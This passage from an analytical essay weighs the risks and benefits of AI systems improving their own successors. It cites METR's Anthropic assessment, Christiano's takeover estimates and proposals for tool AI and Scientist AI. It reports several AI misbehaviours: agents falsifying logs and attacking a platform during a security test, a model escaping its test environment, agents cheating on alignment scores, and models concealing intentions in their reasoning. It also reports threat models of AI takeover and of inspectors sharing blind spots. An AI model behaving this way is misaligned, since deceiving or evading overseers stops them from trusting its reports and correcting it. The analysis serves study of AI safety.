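People can now often spot a model's bad intentions by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Evans points out that if developers reward reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to conceal its intentions, but if they reward only the answers, its reasoning may drift into a strange dialect. Some researchers are also trying forms of reasoning that humans can't read, hoping to improve performance. Human engineers could also choose unreadable reasoning, so it counts towards d only to the extent that automated research makes that choice more likely. It might well, because an AI system instructed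 to raise its successor's scores may not keep the reasoning readable unless told to.

When people can't follow how an AI system builds its successor, they have to rely on AI to check the work. Suppose one AI inspector catches 90% of serious flaws. A second that makes unrelated mistakes would catch 90% of the rest, leaving 1%. But if the second is a copy of the first, it will probably miss the same flaws, and 10% will still get through. An inspector that resembles the model it inspects may also share that model's blind spots.

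Such checks depend on accurate records. In his first lecture, Christiano described AI agents that cheated in a computer security test by manipulating logs and attacking the platform Hugging Face, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). The case shows that an inspector can't assume the logs are genuine. It doesn't show that AI inspectors would cover for one another, because those agents were taking the test rather than grading it.

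AI checking could also reduce the danger. A company could run thousands of AI inspectors day and night, which it could never do with human inspectors, and checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A key question in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, a talk given at Anthropic in April 2025, is whether AI can safely do the research on keeping AI systems to the aims people intend. If it can, handing more of the work to AI might lower d, but otherwise people might go ahead, wrongly believing that the work had been checked.

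### How far the process has gone

The newest evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They didn't test the unreleased models.

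Most of the team concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. A step that used to take twelve months would take about nine months at 1.3 times the old pace and four months at 3 times.

Part of the evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. METR found that Anthropic's models had gained points on it 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that other assumptions about task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fit the data about equally well. METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when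 it included models from all developers, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

People had already argued about whether the speed-up was real. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an earlier analysis of Anthropic's Mythos model, considered whether it came from more computing power or from tuning the model to Anthropic's own tests. METR is now confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. The unreleased models also make a lasting change look more likely than a one-time jump. But Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive than it is.

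METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stresses that this figure is very uncertain. If we take it literally, the pace would have risen to about 1.2 times the old one without AI's help, and a step that used to take twelve months would have taken ten. With AI it takes six, so AI accounts for four of the six months saved. Brinsa mentions a researcher who thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

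In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, far more than a twofold speedup. Both figures could be right. If half the time needed to improve a model were spent on work that AI makes 12 times as fast, and the other half on waiting for training runs, the whole process would go only about 1.8 times as fast.

Such polls are weak evidence in any case. In April 2026, when Anthropic staff were reporting a fourfold gain, Redwood Research doubted, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, that AI helped them as much as working four times as many hours would. In May, METR (2026) criticised a survey that Anthropic had used as evidence that the risk from automated research was very low. The sample was small, the questions were crude, and the company had counted a missing answer as a no. METR agreed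 that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence.

The evidence Anthropic removed is the hardest to assess. The company had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it took out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check. He says the details are commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is serious if speed is part of the danger. But the redactions also let a company that is about to sell shares to the public decide what the public learns about a risk it is creating.

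Anthropic's public account of how much AI was speeding up its research was more reassuring than its private one. In August it told the public that the speedup had not yet reached a factor of 2. In the private version of the same document, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to Brinsa. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR judged that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration".

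In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated, using its own models as raters, that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Benjamin Todd, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly be near full automation by the end of that year. A few months of figures are weak evidence for that forecast. METR's more recent interviews suggest that AI still speeds up research mainly by assisting people, so this remains weak recursion rather than strong. However, METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

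### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

When AI helps build its successors, progress keeps accelerating only if each new model speeds up research by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Suppose each model makes research 30% quicker, but the next improvement of the same size is 20% harder to find. A step that took twelve months is followed by one that takes about eleven, and ten steps later each takes about five months. If each improvement is 40% harder to find than the last, the same 30% speedup isn't enough, and the steps lengthen until, ten steps later, each takes more than two years.

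A doubling so far doesn't show which case we are in. METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because improvements get harder to find and progress depends on ever more computing power. After seeing Anthropic's data, it found no evidence that computing power, training data or a shortage of new ideas would seriously hold back progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident of this, because its view of the obstacles changed several times during the study. The material Anthropic redacted includes METR's evidence on these obstacles.

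Christiano now puts the chance of sustained acceleration at about two-thirds, up from 50% two months earlier, though he says he has little confidence in the data behind this. He compares machine learning with mathematics, where he thinks AI achieved more in October 2026 than people did in the previous decade. He grants that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power. A mathematician can check a proof without training a new model, so progress in mathematics may be a poor guide to how fast AI research can go. But AI companies are putting far more money and effort into automating their own research than into automating mathematics.

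### What Christiano's estimates measure

Christiano gave the three Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. He thinks there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and some real risk within six to twelve months. He defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth, with anyone who tried to stop them as helpless as one person trying to stop the US military.

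As evidence of how fast AI is improving, he cites a Center for AI Safety benchmark of freelance jobs that take about ten hours. AI systems completed fewer than 2% of these jobs acceptably a year ago and now complete around 40%.

People often quote Christiano's numbers together, although they answer different questions:

| His estimate | What it is the chance of | On what condition |
|---|---|---|
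| 4% in one year, 15% in three | a catastrophic loss of control | his overall judgement in September |
| about a coin flip | an AI takeover | people build AI as fast and as easily as they can |
| one in three within a year | AI powerful enough to overthrow a government | nobody slows down |

Infobae gives the September figures, citing Gizmodo, and thezvi gives the one-in-three estimate. Christiano made the coin-flip estimate for the fastest possible development and expects people to go more slowly, so it doesn't necessarily mean that he has become much more worried since September. The one-in-three estimate is the chance that a dangerous system exists, not that it takes over. He also told his audience that any such number is a subjective opinion.

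None of these numbers is d. Much of what worries Christiano in his first lecture would apply equally to systems that people designed, because a model can learn to cheat for high scores no matter who wrote its training code. He also contrasts the fastest development with a more realistic path, but the two differ in haste and care, and AI might do much of the research on both.

### The case that the danger is overstated

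Humans still run the process. McCandlish reads METR's report as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training alone. METR, which also found the doubling, agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. It also thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A company can therefore speed up a great deal before its models become able to cause a catastrophe, but the warning is of little use if nobody acts on it.

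The measured doubling may also overstate progress outside the tests. METR measured progress mainly on tasks whose results are easy to verify, and an AI system that does well on those may be much worse at deciding which experiment to try next. In his interview with Christiano, Dwarkesh Patel asked why revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled. Revenue also depends on prices and competition, not just model quality, so slowing growth is only weak evidence against METR's finding. METR says, however, that its index has sometimes understated how much the models improved in practice.

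Sceptics also question people's motives. According to Infobae, Gizmodo pointed out that urgency helps some AI safety organisations raise money, but thought it cynical to consider only that. A motive to exaggerate doesn't make an estimate wrong. Anthropic also has conflicting motives, since investors may like hearing about fast progress and dislike hearing about catastrophe.

A better objection is that some of the danger comes from speed, not from AI doing the research. If Anthropic had doubled its pace just by hiring more engineers, outsiders would have lost the same six months. And if AI built the next model in six months, the company could wait another six before letting that model build anything. The wait would give reviewers back the time they lost, though it wouldn't by itself remove inherited flaws or make the work easier for people to understand. So d depends partly on how a company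 uses self-improvement, and a careful company might make it much smaller.

No measurement separates the risk added by self-improvement from the risk of capable AI itself. Measuring this added risk, d, directly would require building many pairs of equally capable systems, one built mainly by AI and the other mainly by people, and counting the disasters that followed.

Researchers could test some of the mechanisms more safely by planting the same flaw in several small models, letting AI systems build successors to some and human engineers build successors to the others, and measuring how often the flaw survived. They could also give inspectors the same number of weeks with each successor and compare how many flaws they found. The results would replace the invented 98% with a measured figure for one kind of flaw in small models, but they would not show how often a much more capable model would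 pass on a flaw that nobody had planted.

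## Do the benefits of AI depend on recursive self-improvement?

The break-even formula needs a figure for g, the marginal gain, as well as for d. Suppose AI could help doctors cure forty diseases, and they would still cure thirty-eight if people kept directing the development of each new model. Then g is the value of the other two cures, while B includes the value of all forty.

Self-improvement could raise g by bringing benefits people couldn't otherwise get, or by bringing other benefits sooner, which we have already seen how to value. Any gain in safety lowers d instead.

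### Tools instead of agents

Aguirre, the physicist who called autonomous self-improvement probably the worst idea in history, thinks people can have most of what they want from AI without it. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes artificial general intelligence as a combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A program that reads X-rays better than any doctor has only high intelligence. Aguirre would forbid systems that combine all three traits at or above the level of the most capable humans, and have companies build what he calls Tool AI instead.

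He thinks such tools could revolutionise medicine, speed up science and improve education, and that people could combine them into larger systems while still overseeing the results. To keep companies from going further, he proposes hard caps on the computing power they use to train and run AI. Developers who combined the three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, while makers of more limited systems would get some protection from lawsuits. He doesn't rule out building more independent systems once people understand them well enough.

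Aguirre's proposal mainly limits what kinds of AI companies build, whereas recursive self-improvement is a way of building AI. Human engineers could slowly design a dangerous superintelligence, and an AI system could help design a harmless X-ray reader. So even if tools could provide most of the benefits, we would still have to ask how much AI should help make them.

### Science without an agent

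*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. According to *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy* (Booth, 2025), Yoshua Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to build Scientist AI.

Suppose doctors want to know why a drug helps only some patients. Scientist AI would propose explanations, such as a gene or a difference in diet, and estimate the probability of each. It would then suggest the experiment likely to reduce the uncertainty most. Comparing patients who eat the same food but differ in the gene would help distinguish between the two explanations, while treating more patients might not. People would run the experiment, add the results to the data and ask again. Bengio and colleagues point out that AI has already advanced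 science without being an agent, most famously by predicting how proteins fold.

Scientist AI could also check what other systems do. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that is about to install a software patch. Scientist AI would predict the consequences, and other software could block the patch if serious harm seemed too likely.

This works only if the predictor has no aims of its own. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, suggest two ways to keep it from acquiring any. First, they would label most of its training text as a record of what somebody claimed, so the predictor would treat a company's statement that its product is safe as something to explain, not as a fact. Second, they would never let the effects of its answers influence its training, so training couldn't reward it for steering people.

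The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To let a harmful plan through, the predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. For example, suppose a plan has ten steps and the predictor has a one in ten chance of missing the danger in each. If the mistakes are unrelated, the chance of missing all ten is one in ten billion. But the proof assumes that coordinated mistakes are rare, and it doesn't cover misuse or errors caused by too little data. The researchers also specify what the labelling must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm for it. Scientist AI is therefore a reason to think that people might be able to get much of AI's benefit without agency, but it isn't yet a working alternative.

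The proposal still allows people to use AI in AI research. Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to help people find out whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible and, if so, how to build one. They object to using an untrusted agent for this because it might hide a flaw in the code it wrote.

### Would the tools be good enough?

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that systems that only advise people will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than ones that act. For example, an advisory tool might be slower because a chemist using it has to read each suggestion, carry it out and type in the result, while an agent in charge of a robotic laboratory could run a hundred experiments overnight. *Aren't AIs just tools?* adds that training AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent anyway. OpenAI's o1 model, for instance, broke out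 of its test environment to fix some broken tests.

A weaker technology can still be the better choice. Suppose tools would bring a benefit of 90 with a 4% risk of disaster, agents would bring 100 with a 10% risk, and a disaster would wipe out the benefit and do 100 in harm. (These figures are invented, like the others in this section.) The expected value is then 82.4 for the tools and 80 for the agents. The agents would have to bring a benefit of nearly 103 to justify their extra risk. So Gwern's argument, even if correct, settles the matter only if the difference in usefulness is large enough.

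The difference may also be smaller in medicine than in software. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, says in Business Standard's *AI firms brace for self-improving autonomous systems* that self-improving systems have made rapid gains in games, where results are easy to measure, but that the real world is "way messier". A program can play thousands of games against itself in an afternoon, but researchers testing a drug for Alzheimer's disease must wait to see how patients do. A more capable model might still choose better drugs to test, so g isn't zero even in medicine.

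Competition is a more serious problem for the tools. Companies build agents because their customers want them, and competition puts developers in the same position as the haulage firms with tired drivers. Bengio and colleagues accept that rivalry between companies and between countries favours more autonomous systems. They see global coordination as the only solution, and hope it will be easier to achieve if countries can get many of the benefits safely.

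It may also be easy to turn a tool into an agent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could ask Scientist AI how to achieve a goal, carry out its answer, feed the result back in and ask again. Even a successful Scientist AI would therefore need rules about how people may use it.

### What Clune expects from self-improvement

Jeff Clune co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company that works on self-improving AI, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. He has also co-written warnings about AI, including some about the unique risks of open-ended algorithms, which are creative and can surprise the people who run them. Clune says he has lost sleep over whether to do this work.

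His first reason is the benefits. He hopes for cures for all diseases, enough resources for everyone without further damage to the planet, and nearly free personal education. But he expects these from *superintelligence*. They count towards g only if they require self-improvement, and he doesn't argue that they do.

Clune's second reason, that humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, weakens the first. If somebody will build it whatever he does, the cures will come without his help, and he can take credit only for making the technology arrive sooner or more safely.

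His third reason, that self-improvement could make AI development safer, is therefore the most important. Clune has worked on methods that automatically search AI models for surprising abilities and faults. One method, Rainbow Teaming, generates many different prompts designed to make a model misbehave, so that its developers can fix the weaknesses. This is a real benefit, but an AI system can look for faults in a model without designing the next one.

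It also isn't clear that people who work on self-improvement will generally give safety the priority Clune does. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told the magazine Foom that current research on self-improvement was "unconscionable". The organisers of a workshop on the subject had barely mentioned safety in their proposal. One of them, Mingchen Zhuge, replied that the work was at an early stage and that research on its safety would be very welcome.

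### Can AI do the safety research?

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) tests Clune's third reason more directly. It examines whether AI agents can invent ways to train other models out of ten faults, including flattering users, lying under pressure and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier research, propose a training method and describe it in a short paper before seeing any results. After an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about half an hour and received a score. The agents could read and build on one another's results. They were not allowed to use the test questions or copy answers from a more capable model.

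The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved. If training raised a model's rate of good behaviour from 60% to 80%, the method had closed half the gap to perfection. Each fault had three to five tests, and Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. With two tests, closing 40% of the gap on both scores 40%, but closing 80% on one and 5% on the other scores 20%.

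The agents' scores rose for all ten faults. The top-scoring method for each fault also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues tried selected methods on models up to 4.7 times as large, and the improvements held. The methods largely preserved the models' performance in mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, though they might have damaged abilities nobody measured.

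Twenty-eight human researchers with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea every time, and took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. But only the agents could revise their methods after seeing the scores. Their result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest. They also found that agents did no better starting from a human idea than from one of their own.

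In an experiment that came closer to recursive self-improvement, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a test covering all ten faults, compared with 72% for the released version, which had Anthropic's full safety training. The early version had already received some of that training, so Sonnet 5 wasn't responsible for the whole 65%.

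Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Others imitated the format of the tests or tried to disguise a forbidden plan. None of the methods that the researchers reported for the ten faults came from cheating. However, Claude Opus 4.8 both ran the agents and confirmed the suspected cases, so the count may leave out cheating that this model fails to recognise.

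The largest limitation is that every fault in the study came with a test. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much safety research is too fuzzy to score so easily. For example, it is hard to test whether a well-behaved model would still behave well if it could seize power. An AI system could give a convincing answer containing a serious error that neither people nor other AI systems noticed, and people would then be confident in an unsafe model. Chen and colleagues add that AI may speed up safety work less than capability work because some faults may appear only after days of work, which makes the experiments slow.

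The study supports Clune's claim that AI can help with safety, at least when the faults are easy to measure. People chose the faults, approved the tests and set the rules, while the agents searched for methods that would score well. If AI lowers d in this way, it does so as an assistant, so the study doesn't support letting AI control the process.

### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, the OpenAI employee who compared AI to iron in November 2026, draws a similar line. He wants to allow weak recursion, in which AI helps people improve it, subject to outside evaluation, audits and public reports of worrying incidents. As far as he knows, strong recursion, in which a technology develops its successor alone, has never happened. He wants laws to keep humans in control "in actual fact". Ball was giving his own views, but his employer would benefit from the freedom he defends.

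If he is right, the transfer of control can be separated from the benefits. The benefits seen so far are consistent with this. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says in Mint's *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* that people have for years used older models to help write the code for newer ones, but that attempts to get AI to train and improve new systems have brought only minor improvements. METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, and *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes that contribution as assistance with code. This evidence doesn't show what a much more capable system could do alone.

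The point at which assistance turns into control is harder to find. An engineer might approve 200 changes to a new model in an eight-hour day, which gives her 2.4 minutes for each. If the AI proposes 800 a day a year later, she has 36 seconds for each. She still approves every change, and there was no particular day on which she gave up control, but she can no longer understand most of what she approves.

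Ball points out that METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and he suspects that people did much of the specifying. AI could take over some of that work too. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes companies that hire experts to turn their jobs into practice tasks for AI, and suggests that AI agents could help by interviewing them. If agents also decided which experts to interview, people would still supply the knowledge but would no longer choose what the model learned.

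Companies also have a reason to keep reducing human involvement. In the Anthropic study, an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150, and the human ideas didn't improve the agents' scores. *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a senior colleague of Ball's, expects future systems to increasingly "drive their own development" if progress continues. That would move weak recursion towards the strong kind. He favours stronger safeguards and, when necessary, a coordinated slowdown.

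The law can set a limit even when a change is gradual, as it does for drivers' blood alcohol, although nobody becomes unfit to drive at one exact moment. A rule for AI could cover particular acts, which are easier to identify than "control". For example, it could forbid an AI system to start training its successor, alter the tests that the successor must pass, or increase its own computing budget, unless a person who can explain the decision approves it. A company might respond by having an engineer approve every request without considering it, so inspectors should also check how often engineers refuse, because engineers who approve 10,000 requests and refuse none probably aren't making the decisions.

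### Three ways to build the next model

We can apply the break-even test to three routes: research that people do without AI, research in which AI helps but people keep control, and autonomous succession, in which each AI system builds the next without people. As in the earlier example, the table uses a risk of 10% for the human-led route, a risk of 16% for the autonomous route, and a loss of 100 from a disaster.

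| Route | Upside | Risk of disaster | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-led research | 100 | 10% | 80 |
| AI-assisted research under human control | 115 | 11% | 91 |
| Autonomous succession | 120 | 16% | 85 |

AI assistance easily passes the test. It adds 1 percentage point of risk to human-led research, so it needs a gain of about 2.2 to justify that risk, and its gain is 15. If AI also improves safety enough to lower the total risk below 10%, it is worth using even without any other gain.

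People who could have AI-assisted research should compare autonomous succession with that option. Autonomous succession brings only 5 more units of benefit than assisted research, for 5 extra points of risk, and would have to bring nearly 13 more to justify that risk. It looks better when compared with human-led research, because it brings 20 more units and needs only 14.3, but assistance alone would have brought 15 of those 20. Someone who defends full autonomy by listing everything AI has done for research repeats the package-deal mistake by crediting autonomy with those 15 units.

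Autonomy could be justified under other figures. If it added 2 points of risk instead of 5, a gain of 5 would be just enough. It could also be justified if it brought major benefits that people couldn't get with an AI assistant, however long they worked. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam doubts that autonomy would bring a sudden leap, and estimates that the feedback from AI improving AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. If Naam is right, autonomous succession is less dangerous than many people fear, but also less beneficial than its supporters hope. It would be inconsistent for a company to promise investors explosive progress while assuring regulators that it won't happen.

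The table also assumes that a company that chooses assistance will stay with it. But the company might drift into autonomy without preparing for it. If that carried a 30% risk of disaster, drifting would be worth only 54, even with an upside of 120. Assistance would then be better than human-led research only if the chance of drifting were below about 30%. Ball's position therefore depends on how well people can enforce the boundary between assistance and autonomy. Someone who thinks the drift is almost certain could reasonably reject weak recursion too, even though it is useful and fairly safe in itself.

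### Is it uranium?

The cigar comparison fits best if "recursive self-improvement" means removing human control when AI-assisted research would bring nearly the same benefits. Even then, autonomy would probably bring some gain, since a company that didn't wait for human approval could move faster and pay fewer engineers. Recursive self-improvement would then be more like the speeding van than the uranium, unless the gain is small enough to ignore.

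The comparison with uranium in a cigar fails if "recursive self-improvement" covers every use of AI to improve AI, as it does for some companies. Without AI, AI research would be slower, and people would lose a useful way to find and fix faults. We also know that uranium adds nothing to a cigar, but nobody has measured how much benefit would come from AI systems developing their successors autonomously.

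A smoker can leave uranium out of a cigar, but AI assistance may gradually turn into autonomy. Suppose a cigar factory uses a sealed radioactive gauge to check how tightly its machines pack the leaf. The gauge makes the cigars better and is safe as long as none of its radioactive material gets into the tobacco. The owner has a good reason to keep the gauge and no reason to put that material in the cigars, but if he can't stop the gauge leaking, he should go back to checking the cigars by hand.
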